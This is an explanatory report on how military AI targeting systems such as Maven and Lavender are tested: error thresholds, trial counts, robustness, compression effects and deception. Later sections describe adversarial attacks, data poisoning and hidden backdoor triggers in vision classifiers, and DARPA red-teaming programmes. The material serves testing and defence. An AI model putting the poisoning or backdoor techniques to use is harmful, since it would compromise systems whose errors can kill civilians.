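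The harm done by a false flag depends on how the flag is used. If it only sends a second drone to look, 15 false flags may waste an hour or two of flying. If it goes to a tired reviewer who approves most of what appears on the screen, each one may lead to the deaths of the people in a vehicle. A threshold that is sensible for planning surveillance can therefore be reckless for drawing up a strike list, and an error rate that testers approved for surveillance shouldn't be treated as approved for strikes.

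Anyone who chooses a threshold weighs civilian deaths against missed launchers, perhaps without knowing it. Some people will object to putting the two into one formula. A force can make the comparison openly, without putting a price on a life, by writing down how many false flags it will accept for each additional launcher found and who made that decision.

A testable requirement might read: "The system must find at least 90% of launchers and flag at most 0.1% of other vehicles, using this drone camera by day over open desert, with the threshold fixed before the test. At least 90% of the system's flags must be right when one vehicle in 100 is a launcher." It would also need to specify which other vehicles the test includes, and whether testers count vehicles, images or boxes.

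Nobody knows the exact base rate in a war, especially when the enemy hides its launchers, so the requirement should cover a range of base rates. If a system exactly meets the limits above, 90% of its flags would be correct at one launcher per 100 vehicles, but only 47% at one per 1,000. A force that might use the system in both settings needs to know this before deploying it.

### How many trials are needed

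Suppose testers want to show that a system mistakes fewer than 1% of other vehicles for launchers. They show it vehicles that aren't launchers and count the false positives. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, this chance is 37% for 100 trials, so 100 trials without a false positive are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

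The number of error-free trials needed to show a rate below p with confidence C is:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation, here 300. "95% confidence" means that a system with a true rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good, which would also depend on what testers knew about it before the test.

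The lower the error rate to be shown, the more trials it takes. Showing a rate below 0.1%, as in the desert requirement above, takes 2,995 trials without an error. Recall has to be tested separately, with real launchers. To show that recall is above 90%, the system must detect 29 launchers without missing any. Where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a force would have to film about 2,900 vehicles to find 29 launchers.

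A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. Testers can allow one or two errors and run more trials, with the same protection against a system whose true rate is 1%:

| False positives allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

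A system with half the permitted error rate would still fail the shortest test almost four times in five. The contractor would complain, with some justification, and the office in charge would be tempted to rerun the test or explain away the failure. Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good.

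### Separate conditions

The 299 trials cover only the conditions in which testers ran them. If a force wants to certify the system separately for 20 combinations of terrain, weather and sensor, it needs 20 × 299 = 5,980 error-free trials. Separate tests are worthwhile because performance can vary widely between places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines.

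A single test of 299 vehicles drawn at random from all 20 conditions would establish only the average rate for that mixture. A system could wrongly flag 15% of vehicles in one condition and 0.2% in each of the other 19, and its average would still be 0.94%, below the limit. It could therefore be certified even though it would be useless in the first condition.

Even an excellent system, with a true error rate of 0.1% on every test, has only about one chance in 400 of passing all twenty zero-error tests. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% on every test has about a 64% chance of passing at least one by luck. Longer tests that allow a few errors make it less likely that a good system will fail. Requiring more than 95% confidence in each test makes lucky passes less likely, but takes still more trials.

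The number of conditions also grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather, two sensors and three viewing angles make 72 combinations, which would require 21,528 trials. Testers can run fewer trials by using a statistical model that estimates the effect of weather, for example, from data on all the terrains together. This assumes that haze affects desert and forest images in much the same way. Where that assumption is doubtful or a mistake would be especially serious, a full separate test is safer.

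### Video frames are not independent trials

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, and video frames of the same object are not. A drone that films one parked car for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 frames. If the detector correctly ignores the car in the first frame, it will probably ignore it in the other 299, which are almost the same picture. Counting each frame as a trial would give a tester enough trials for a certificate, even though the detector had been tested on only one vehicle.

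Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are for frames of the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ = 0.9, 300 frames of ten cars, with 30 frames each, are worth about 11 independent trials. Eleven trials without an error can show only that the false-positive rate is below about 24%. The calculation is rough, but much closer to the truth than treating the frames as 300 independent trials.

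Results from different vehicles can also be correlated. A hundred cars filmed on one sunny morning in one town share the light, the road surface and the drone's height. Twenty-nine pictures of launchers may all show one captured launcher on one test range. Testers should therefore spread trials across flights, sites and days, and count these as well as vehicles.

More data of the same kind won't correct this. A million images from one valley would give a very precise estimate of how the system performs, but only in that valley. Smith and colleagues therefore want an independent team to inspect the data that developers used for training and evaluation and compare it with a sample from where the system will operate. The team should also train and evaluate the model in conditions like those it will operate in, as far as its access allows. It must be independent of both the developers and the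 people who run the mission, so that its members can report bad results without fearing for their careers.

Some systems keep learning from new data after deployment, so trials of last month's version provide only indirect evidence about this month's. Testers can run the old images again on the new version, provided developers haven't since used them for training.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

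Very few accuracy figures for real targeting systems are public, and the published figures omit most of what a tester would want to know.

The earliest accuracy figure for Maven dates from its first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in December 2017. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Defense One reported that after a week the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and different types of building in video from ScanEagle drones with about 80% accuracy.

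The most quoted figures date from 2024. According to the Air Force Times version of Livingstone's article, Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy drops below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility. The article attributes the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year, so they are not measurements from the Iran war, although many readers have probably seen them in stories about it.

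The drop from 80% to 60% doesn't show that Maven got worse. Distinguishing people from vehicles and buildings is easier than distinguishing one kind of vehicle from another, and the later tests may have used different sensors over different terrain.

"Correctly identify" most naturally means the share of real objects that the system labeled correctly. If so, the 60% is close to recall, and it doesn't show how many labels Maven put on things that weren't there or weren't targets. A system with 60% recall could be right in nearly all its labels or in hardly any. If the figure is instead the share of labels that were right, it is precision, and four labels in ten were wrong. Livingstone presents the 60% as confirming a remark by Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Matviyuk's remark is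 plainly about recall, so the Pentagon's figure can confirm it only if that figure also measures recall.

The article doesn't give the number of objects in the test, the categories Maven had to choose from, the threshold it used or the definition of adverse conditions. The number of objects probably matters less than whether the analysts and the software saw the same images and how long the analysts had to look at them. Even if the analysts and the software were each tested on only 50 independent objects, a gap of 24 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance.

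Even if the comparison was fair, it doesn't follow that analysts should do the work alone. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, points out that algorithms can search more than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Suppose analysts have time to watch a tenth of the video and find 84% of the objects in it. If the objects are evenly spread, the analysts have found 8.4% of the total, while software that searches all the video finds 60%. This is a good argument for using the software to decide where analysts look, but a much weaker one for putting its labels straight onto a target list, because the number of false positives also grows with the amount of video.

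Public claims about Maven's success mostly concern this kind of output. CSIS quotes an assessment of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were right. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps' work with Maven, leaves out details of the system that were not appropriate to publish.

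The 2024 figures seem to be the latest public ones. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since the exercises but gives no accuracy figure, and supporters who say Maven is now much better haven't published one either. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed against Iran. Critics who quote 60% as the accuracy of today's Maven are relying on an old figure, because the models have had at least two more years of development.

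One could try to judge accuracy from the harm that strikes cause. Shabibi (2026) investigated civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's models in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, the version published by the monitoring group Airwars, he reports that harm increased and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This undercuts claims that AI has already made American strikes safer, but it can't establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, and outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest without knowing which they were.

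### The 90% reported for Lavender

Press reports also give 90% accuracy for Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The figure deserves the same caution as +972 Magazine's disputed account of the system.

A 90% accuracy figure for Lavender could mean different things, depending on the denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 of 2.3 million people are members of an armed group. If 90% is precision, the share of flagged people who are members, then one in ten flagged people is not a member. If Lavender correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of everyone else, it flags 27,000 members and 227,000 other people, so about nine flags in ten are wrong. If 90% is overall accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, then a program that flagged nobody would score higher, at almost 99%.

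Precision is the most favourable reading of the figure for the system, and probably the most natural one if somebody checked a sample of flagged names. It would not account for members whom Lavender missed, and it would hold only for the threshold in use at the time of the check. It would also depend on how the checkers decided who was a member. If they consulted the same phone records and contacts that had produced the score, they were measuring whether people and the machine reached the same result from the same evidence. And if "member" included people with no part in the fighting, a correct label would not make someone a lawful target.

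The 90% figure alone also doesn't show whether it applies before or after human review. According to the +972 report, as Wolf summarises it, the operator checked only that the person was male, because there were no known female operatives. This check removes women the system flagged by mistake, but none of the wrongly flagged men.

In its public replies, the Israeli military has said more about the role of its software than about how accurate it is. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the military describing its information systems in general as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Wolf reports a similar Israeli argument that one should look at the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. If the process worked that way, the relevant figure is the share of wrong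 names left after the analysts had finished, which neither statement gives.

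## How robustness to changed conditions and deception is tested

An accuracy figure describes how a model performed on its test images. Images in a war differ from these because the drone flies higher, snow falls, or the enemy adds new armour to its trucks and hides them under nets. Robustness tests measure how much accuracy the model loses under such changes, so that a force can decide where to use it.

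### Why a classifier fails on unfamiliar images

During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers until its labels match the correct answers for the training images. The model may rely on any feature that separates the categories in those images, even one unrelated to the objects it is meant to identify. A well-known example involves MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of military vehicles. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (Scharf, Trenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that models often learn to use the ground around the vehicles in MSTAR instead of the vehicles. Such a model does well on other MSTAR images but badly on vehicles in other locations.

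A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use. The shift can be sudden, as when a force moves from desert to jungle, or gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, mentions changing landscapes, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software as causes.

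The confidence score often gives no warning. Many classifiers calculate it with the softmax function, which turns a raw score z for each of k categories into a share:

confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

If the raw scores are 6 for "tank", 3 for "truck" and 1 for "car", the confidence in "tank" is about 95%. Because the confidence values for all the listed categories always add up to 100%, this number measures only how far "tank" is ahead of the other categories on the list. A combine harvester that produces the same raw scores also gets the label "tank" with 95% confidence.

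In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program's confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Engineers first had the program find one surface-to-surface missile in sensor data captured at a slant. They then switched to a different sensor and had it look for several missiles from almost straight above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

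The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the poor performance, although people often cite it as evidence about viewing angle. Simpson didn't say how many images the test used, but the gap between 25% and 90% is so wide that even 20 independent images would be enough to rule out bad luck.

### Choosing what to vary

A claim that a system is robust should specify which measure has to hold up and which changes it has to survive. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The paper is about the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, but both questions apply to a targeting model. For example, recall might hold up in fog while false positives increase. How much loss is tolerable depends on the use, as the paper argues, and so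 does the choice of threshold.

Testers start from the places and seasons in which the force expects to use the system and list what could differ from the training data:

| Condition | What testers vary | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Height and direction of the sensor | A shape familiar from the side looks different from above |
| Weather and light | Fog, rain, snow, low sun | Contrast drops or the background changes |
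| Occlusion | How much of the vehicle a wall, tree or net covers | The parts that distinguish it disappear |
| Image compression | The method and how much data it keeps | Fine detail vanishes or false detail appears |
| Vehicle variants | Turret position, added armour, cargo, damage | A known vehicle no longer resembles its training images |
| Unknown objects | Farm machinery, wrecks, vehicles from other countries | The model gives them a military label |

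Angle matters even more in radar than in ordinary photographs. A radar image of a vehicle consists largely of a few bright points where the vehicle reflects the signal back to the sensor. Zhou and colleagues warn that a small change in angle can change which points dominate. They distinguish standard operating conditions, which resemble the training data, from extended ones, in which the angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor differs. Models trained under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones.

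MSTAR, the usual radar benchmark, hardly tests robustness to changed conditions. In a common MSTAR test, the training images show vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal and the test images from 15 degrees. Scharf and colleagues split their images into training and test sets at random, which makes the test even easier, and one of their models reached 99.05% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues consider MSTAR close to saturated, meaning that scores are so high that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Newer datasets are broader. ATRNet-STAR, from China, has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, compared with 14,557 images of 10 types in MSTAR.

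Unknown objects need a different kind of scoring because none of the model's labels is correct for them. Testers show the model tractors, wrecks and civilian lorries that were absent from training, and count how many it labels as military with a score above the operating threshold. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), an essay for the US Naval Institute, explains that the system gives an answer even when no pattern from training applies. Software can try to detect unfamiliar inputs during operations, but testers still have to measure how often it misses them.

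### Changing one condition, then several

Testers first change one condition and keep everything else fixed, which the Air Force comparison didn't do. To test the effect of angle, for example, they would fly the same sensor past the same missiles at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. If accuracy collapsed, they would know the angle was responsible and roughly where the collapse began.

Testing one change at a time can miss failures that appear only when two conditions coincide. Suppose fog alone lowers a model's recall by 5 percentage points and a steep downward viewing angle alone lowers it by 10. Together they could lower it by 40 points, rather than the sum of about 15, if the model relies on a vehicle's shadow at steep angles and fog removes the shadow.

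Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, since even six conditions with three levels each make 729. But 18 well-chosen combinations can include every possible pair of levels at least once. Testers can run those 18 and then look more closely at the ones where the system performs worst. This method finds most failures caused by two conditions together, but it may miss a failure that occurs only when three combine, such as fog, a steep angle and a turret turned backwards.

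### Plotting accuracy against severity

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP models on images of military vehicles, covering from 0% to 100% of each image in steps of 5%. This shows whether performance declines slowly or suddenly, which a test at one level of fog or snow can't do. CLIP models learn from large numbers of captioned internet images, so they can match a picture to a phrase such as "T-72 tank" without special training on tanks.

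The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, collected about 50 public images for each of 18 vehicle classes and kept about 30 per class for testing. They covered these test images in five ways: with a grey area spreading from one side, like a wall in front of the vehicle; six grey bars imitating trees; simulated rain; simulated snow; and a grid of blanked-out squares.

To compare many curves, they calculated a normalised area under the curve (NAUC), which is in effect:

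NAUC = average accuracy over all levels of occlusion / accuracy with no occlusion

A value of 1 would mean that covering the picture made no difference. No useful model can reach it, because a fully covered picture leaves nothing to recognise.

Small scattered marks reduced accuracy more than large solid ones. One model was correct on 81.0% of clear images, but its accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points when bars covered 80% of the image and by about 60 points when rain covered the same amount. Rain breaks up every part of the vehicle, while solid marks leave the uncovered parts intact. Heat maps for a similar model showed its attention starting to shift to the background when rain covered only 20% of the image.

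A buyer who compared only scores on clear images would have missed this weakness. Two models with different internal designs were both correct on 34.8% of clear images, but under snow one had an NAUC of 60.0% and the other 38.2%.

Training on the 18 vehicle classes greatly improved accuracy on clear images but had mixed effects under snow. The last column below shows the average accuracy over all levels of snow, which is the product of the previous two columns.

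| Version of one model | Accuracy on clear images | NAUC under snow | Average accuracy under snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these vehicles | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Only the final layer trained | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Whole model trained | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

(The abstract gives 88.0% rather than 84.0% for the second version.) The untrained version is the most robust of the three by NAUC, but the fully trained version was at least as accurate at every level of snow. Its NAUC is lower because its accuracy started higher and had further to fall. A force choosing between them should take the fully trained one. NAUC is useful for studying why models fail, but testers need the accuracy curve to decide in which conditions a model is accurate enough.

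The second version is more worrying. With snow covering 30% of the picture, it was correct on 43.1% of images, compared with 49.1% for the untrained version. The six-point gap could be partly due to chance, since the team ran each test only once, on roughly 540 images. Even so, the second version's 28-point improvement on clear images did not carry over to moderate snow.

### Compression can create targets as well as hide them

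Satellites and aircraft often record more data than their radio links can carry, so they compress it. The usual measures of compression show how closely the result resembles the original image. In the preprint *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026), Chrabot, who works for the company Signal Current, examined whether software could still recognise and detect objects after compression.

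For recognition, he used 300 MSTAR images of three Soviet-designed armoured vehicles. He trained the classifier on uncompressed images, then kept it unchanged while he altered the compression:

| Compression method | Bits per sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% |
| JPEG2000, an image format | 3.9 | 89.7% |
| HEVC, a video format | 3.5 | 88.3% |
| Block-adaptive quantisation, standard on radar satellites | 4.1 | 58.3% |
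| HEVC | 1.4 | 48.0% |
| JPEG2000 | 1.0 | 57.7% |

The sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the first three results are practically equal. Accuracy dropped to 48.0% in one harsh setting, compared with about 33% for guessing among three classes, but this doesn't mean that compression ruins radar recognition in general. The amount of data is also a poor guide by itself, because at around four bits one method left accuracy intact and another lowered it by 31 points. Chrabot first ran the test with a weaker classifier, which was 86.0% accurate on uncompressed images. Because a weak classifier might exaggerate the losses, he trained the stronger one used for the figures above and repeated the test, and the pattern hardly changed.

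Detection failed differently, with far more objects added than missed. On a radar image of the port of Vancouver, a detector found 22,860 objects before compression. After JPEG2000 compression to two bits per sample, it still found 91% of them, which would pass a test that counted only missed objects. But it also reported 34,916 detections with no counterpart in the original output, about 15 times what Chrabot's rule allows (10% of the original number). His reference was the detector's own output on the uncompressed image rather than ground truth, so the study measures the effect of compression and doesn't show how many of the original detections were real.

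Image quality didn't reliably predict these results either. On the same scene, two settings had almost identical quality scores, 8.8 and 8.9 decibels, but the detector kept 68% of its detections with one and 98% with the other. An image that looks fine to an engineer or analyst can still be unusable for the model.

### Turning the curve into limits of use

Once testers have curves, they can mark where each one crosses the requirement. Suppose a force requires a system to find at least 80% of launchers, and wants 95% confidence that it does. Testers show it 200 launchers at each of four levels of visibility, with these invented results:

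| Visibility | Launchers found | Measured recall | Lowest plausible recall (95% confidence) | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 190 of 200 | 95% | 92% | Yes |
| 5 km | 176 of 200 | 88% | 84% | Yes |
| 3 km | 166 of 200 | 83% | 78% | No |
| 1 km | 130 of 200 | 65% | 59% | No |

At 3 km the measured recall is above the requirement, but the true recall might be below it. The force can set the limit at 5 km or test more launchers at 3 km. If the system kept finding 83% of them, it would take about 500 launchers to show that the true recall was at least 80%. Testers should also plot a curve for false positives and use the stricter of the two limits, since the detector in Chrabot's study would have passed if judged only on recall.

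A limit is useful only if somebody can check it before relying on the system. A limit such as "visibility of at least 5 km, camera between 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, compression at the tested setting or milder" can be checked against instruments and settings, unlike "not in bad weather". The person using the screen may not know that a weak radio link has switched the feed to heavier compression. The National Academies want operators to receive test results in this form, as the environments and constraints within which the system has met its requirements.

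Limits also apply only to the combinations of conditions in which testers measured them. If testers measured the effect of fog with the camera at 45 degrees, the 5 km limit may not hold at 70 degrees. A new sensor, a software update or a new version of the enemy's launcher is a reason to repeat at least the tests near the old limit.

### Are synthetic images good enough for testing?

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians, since a carmaker can collect pictures of pedestrians by driving around. No force has thousands of photographs of an enemy's newest missile launcher in snow, from every angle, so developers use synthetic images, which software generates from real data or three-dimensional models.

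Synthetic images also allow better experiments in some respects. Testers can change only the angle, know exactly what is in every picture, and produce as many levels of fog as they need. The TNO team could plot accuracy in 5% steps of snow cover because it had added the snow by computer, which gave it control that real snowfall doesn't allow.

A simulation contains only the differences its makers thought to include. TNO simulated snow by adding grey dots, up to three pixels wide, to an otherwise clear picture. Real snow also lies on the vehicle, hides its markings and brightens the ground. Zhou and colleagues report that simulated radar images differ enough from measured ones to limit their direct use, although the simulated images can partly make up for a shortage of data. Radar is particularly hard to simulate because the image depends on how the signal bounces between surfaces, including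 small fittings that a computer model may omit.

If developers train a model with the same simulator that testers use, the model can learn the simulator's quirks and score well for that reason. Van Woerden and colleagues sensibly recommend training with artificial occlusions that resemble real ones, but a later test with the same grey dots would no longer be a good measure of performance in snow. Jatho and Kroll noted in 2022 that training on one kind of image distortion improved performance on that kind but not on others. Testers should therefore keep some kinds of distortion secret from the developers.

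These objections count far more against a good result than against a bad one. A failure in simulated fog is an easily obtained reason to test fog further, while a pass shows only that the model copes with the simulator's version of fog. It therefore makes sense to search for weak points with synthetic images and to set the limits of use with real ones. Where real images are scarce, testers can at least compare simulated and real results under a few conditions. If the simulator predicts 85% recall at a visibility of 5 km and a field trial finds 60%, testers have little reason to trust its predictions for 3 km.

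### Testing against deception

Bad weather causes errors by chance, while an enemy can exploit a model's weak points deliberately. Armies have used camouflage and decoys for centuries, and both can also work against software. Camouflage makes a detector miss real targets, while decoys produce false positives and draw fire. Altering an object's surface can change the label the model gives it, even when the object is in plain view. Altered training data can damage the model months before anyone uses it.

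In a field trial for camouflage and decoys, one team hides vehicles and sets up decoys, and another runs the system without knowing where they are. Testers then report recall separately for hidden and exposed vehicles, because a combined figure would depend on how many vehicles the first team chose to hide. Zhou and colleagues say early radar studies already separated the two. For decoys, testers report the share that the system labels as real. The ground truth has to record an inflatable tank as a decoy, because otherwise the system is scored as correct when it labels the decoy a tank.

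Adding sensors can help expose deception. An inflatable tank that fools a camera may look cold in an infrared image, and the mismatch gives an analyst a reason to look again. But Jatho and Kroll point out that each added sensor is also another input to manipulate, and that the effect of adding sensors on robustness against deception was an open question when they wrote. Testers should try to deceive each sensor separately and then all of them together.

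Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can also make a classifier give the wrong label, even when people can't see the changes. How much this matters in war is disputed. The National Academies conclude that attacks that need unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary cyber protection. An attacker who can alter a video feed at will may have easier ways to cause harm. But in the same chapter, the National Academies warn that an attack developed on a freely available model sometimes works on a different one, and that some attacks only require a change to the scene in front of the camera. A physical change has to work at a distance, from different angles and in bad light, which laboratory tests on stored images don't measure.

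### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Fog and dirt call for an average: how often is the model right, over the conditions it will probably meet? Deception calls for something stricter, because an opponent picks the condition. For a set of allowed changes to an image:

average-case accuracy = share of all changed images that the model labels correctly

worst-case accuracy = share of original images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change

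Suppose testers have 1,000 images and allow 1,000 different changes to each. If the model fails on exactly one change per image, its average-case accuracy is 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. A test with random changes would probably show accuracy close to 99.9%.

There are usually too many possible changes to an image to try them all, so testers use methods that search for damaging ones. If these fool the model on 300 of 1,000 test images, its worst-case accuracy is at most 70%. It could be much lower, because a better search might fool the model on more. This is why a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, and why reported defences often fail against new kinds of attack.

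Certified bounds give a minimum for worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a specified limit can alter the label the system gives a particular image. If testers can certify the correct label on 450 of the 1,000 images, worst-case accuracy for that limit is at least 45%. The true value then lies between 45% and 70%.

One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and reports the most frequent label. If that label comes up with probability p, greater than one half, it can't change as long as the alteration to the image is smaller than:

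radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Because testers estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

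A radius of 0.32 allows only small changes. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, every pixel can change by only 0.0032 if all change equally, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. If the change is confined to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each can change by about eight steps. A camouflage net or a coat of paint changes the pixels much more than that, so the certificate covers neither. It also guarantees only that the label is stable, so if the model labels the baker's van a military truck, that wrong label may still be certified.

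Developers often train a model on deceptive examples to make it more robust. The National Academies found that defences designed against known attacks don't work well against new ones, and that performance on ordinary data often falls when robustness to attacks improves. Testers therefore have to repeat the fog and snow tests after such training. The Academies also found that nobody understood well how these attacks affect people and AI working together, which is the case that matters for decision support.

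### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Scharf and colleagues showed that a model trained on altered data can pass an ordinary accuracy test. They made barely visible changes to the backgrounds of MSTAR images, different for each vehicle class, in both the training and the test data. The resulting model was 99.86% accurate on the altered test images and 82.18% accurate on clean ones. In a second experiment with a much smaller alteration, the figures were 99.3% and 92.68%. On the altered test images, both models scored slightly higher than the model trained on clean data, which scored 99.05%.

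Test images from the same source as the training images can share the same alteration, so the independent test set that the Pentagon's manual requires has to come from a different source. Scharf and colleagues also found a sign of alteration without using clean images. They work with tensor networks, a type of model that lets them calculate directly how much each pixel contributes to the classification. In the altered models, background pixels contributed far too much. This calculation doesn't carry over directly to ordinary neural networks, and independent confirmation would be welcome because several of the researchers work for Tensor AI Solutions.

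Testing on clean data reveals this kind of poisoning because the model performs worse. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the image, then gives the label an attacker chose. Since the test images don't contain the pattern, the model scores as well as one without a backdoor.

The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers "intractable". Even if triggers were limited to five-by-five squares of black and white pixels, there would be about 34 million patterns and, in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, 15,376 positions for each. Testing every combination would take over 500 billion trials for a single image. A trigger could also be larger, have colours or resemble an everyday object.

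The remaining ways to guard against backdoors are indirect. A force can control who has access to the training data and record where the data came from. Specialists can search a model for suspicious behaviour, though finding none doesn't prove that none exists. The National Academies also suggest that testers plant a simulated backdoor in a copy of the model, make the copy fail, and check whether the software that monitors its performance detects the failure. This tests the monitoring software but doesn't show that the real model is free of triggers.

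### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has run two programmes on these problems. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to identify vulnerabilities and the properties that make models more robust, according to *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. DARPA's own page on the programme, also titled *GARD*, describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of a model and became more effective against defences.

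GARD's best-documented products are shared testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a platform on which researchers can repeat the same attacks against different defences. ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site on government contracting, also mentions a public set of images showing physical patches designed to mislead detectors. Two years later, the National Academies judged benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. GARD's tools address only part of that weakness, because a patch in a photograph is closer to battlefield conditions than an altered image file but still far from the attacks of an enemy who adapts.

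DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported in March 2024 that DARPA had passed defensive capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. No measurement of how much these capabilities reduce errors in a fielded targeting system appears to be public.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) moves testing from stored images to whole machines. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much earlier work concerned natural changes in the data. DARPA adds that most demonstrations of deliberate attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the results may not hold in a military operation.

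The programme is therefore building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the armed forces could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a plan for four months of preparation followed by nine months with four exercises. Those nine months were to include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles and baseline measurements for both attackers and defenders. The baselines could show how much effort a successful attack takes, which a benchmark score does not measure.

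SABER's public record so far consists mainly of plans and contracts, and no results from its exercises seem to have been published. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year award of $4 million that includes field tests. The results will cover models that detect and classify, and attacks on the computers that run those models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that language models are outside the programme's focus, so SABER won't test the part of a system like Maven that summarises intelligence for the reviewer.

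## Software for checking test data and running the tests

Testers can calculate precision or recall in a spreadsheet, but they need specialized software to find duplicate images among thousands or to produce thirty levels of haze. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) funds a set of such tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC).

Suppose a contractor delivers a classifier that sorts vehicles in drone images into launchers, army trucks, civilian trucks and cars. It was correct on 94% of the contractor's 2,000 test images. The military wants to use it in a mountainous region that its drones have only just begun to film. Before running the classifier, testers should check whether those 2,000 images support the 94% figure.

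### Copies and leakage

If a test image also appears in the training data, the classifier may have memorized that image instead of learning to recognize the kind of vehicle in it. Suppose a classifier scores 94% on 2,000 test images, but 600 of them are near copies of training images and it gets all 600 right. Its accuracy on the other 1,400 is then 91.4%, so its error rate on new images is 8.6%, not 6%.

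*Data Integrity*, a page of DataEval's documentation, describes three ways that DataEval, the JATIC tool for checking data, looks for copies. To find exact copies, DataEval turns each image file into a short code called a hash, and two images with the same hash are almost certainly identical. To find near copies, it computes a perceptual hash by shrinking the image, separating broad shapes from fine detail, and recording whether each of the broadest components is above or below the median. The result is a string of ones and zeros, and two images count as near copies if their strings differ in only a few places. One version of the perceptual hash also catches rotated and mirrored copies.

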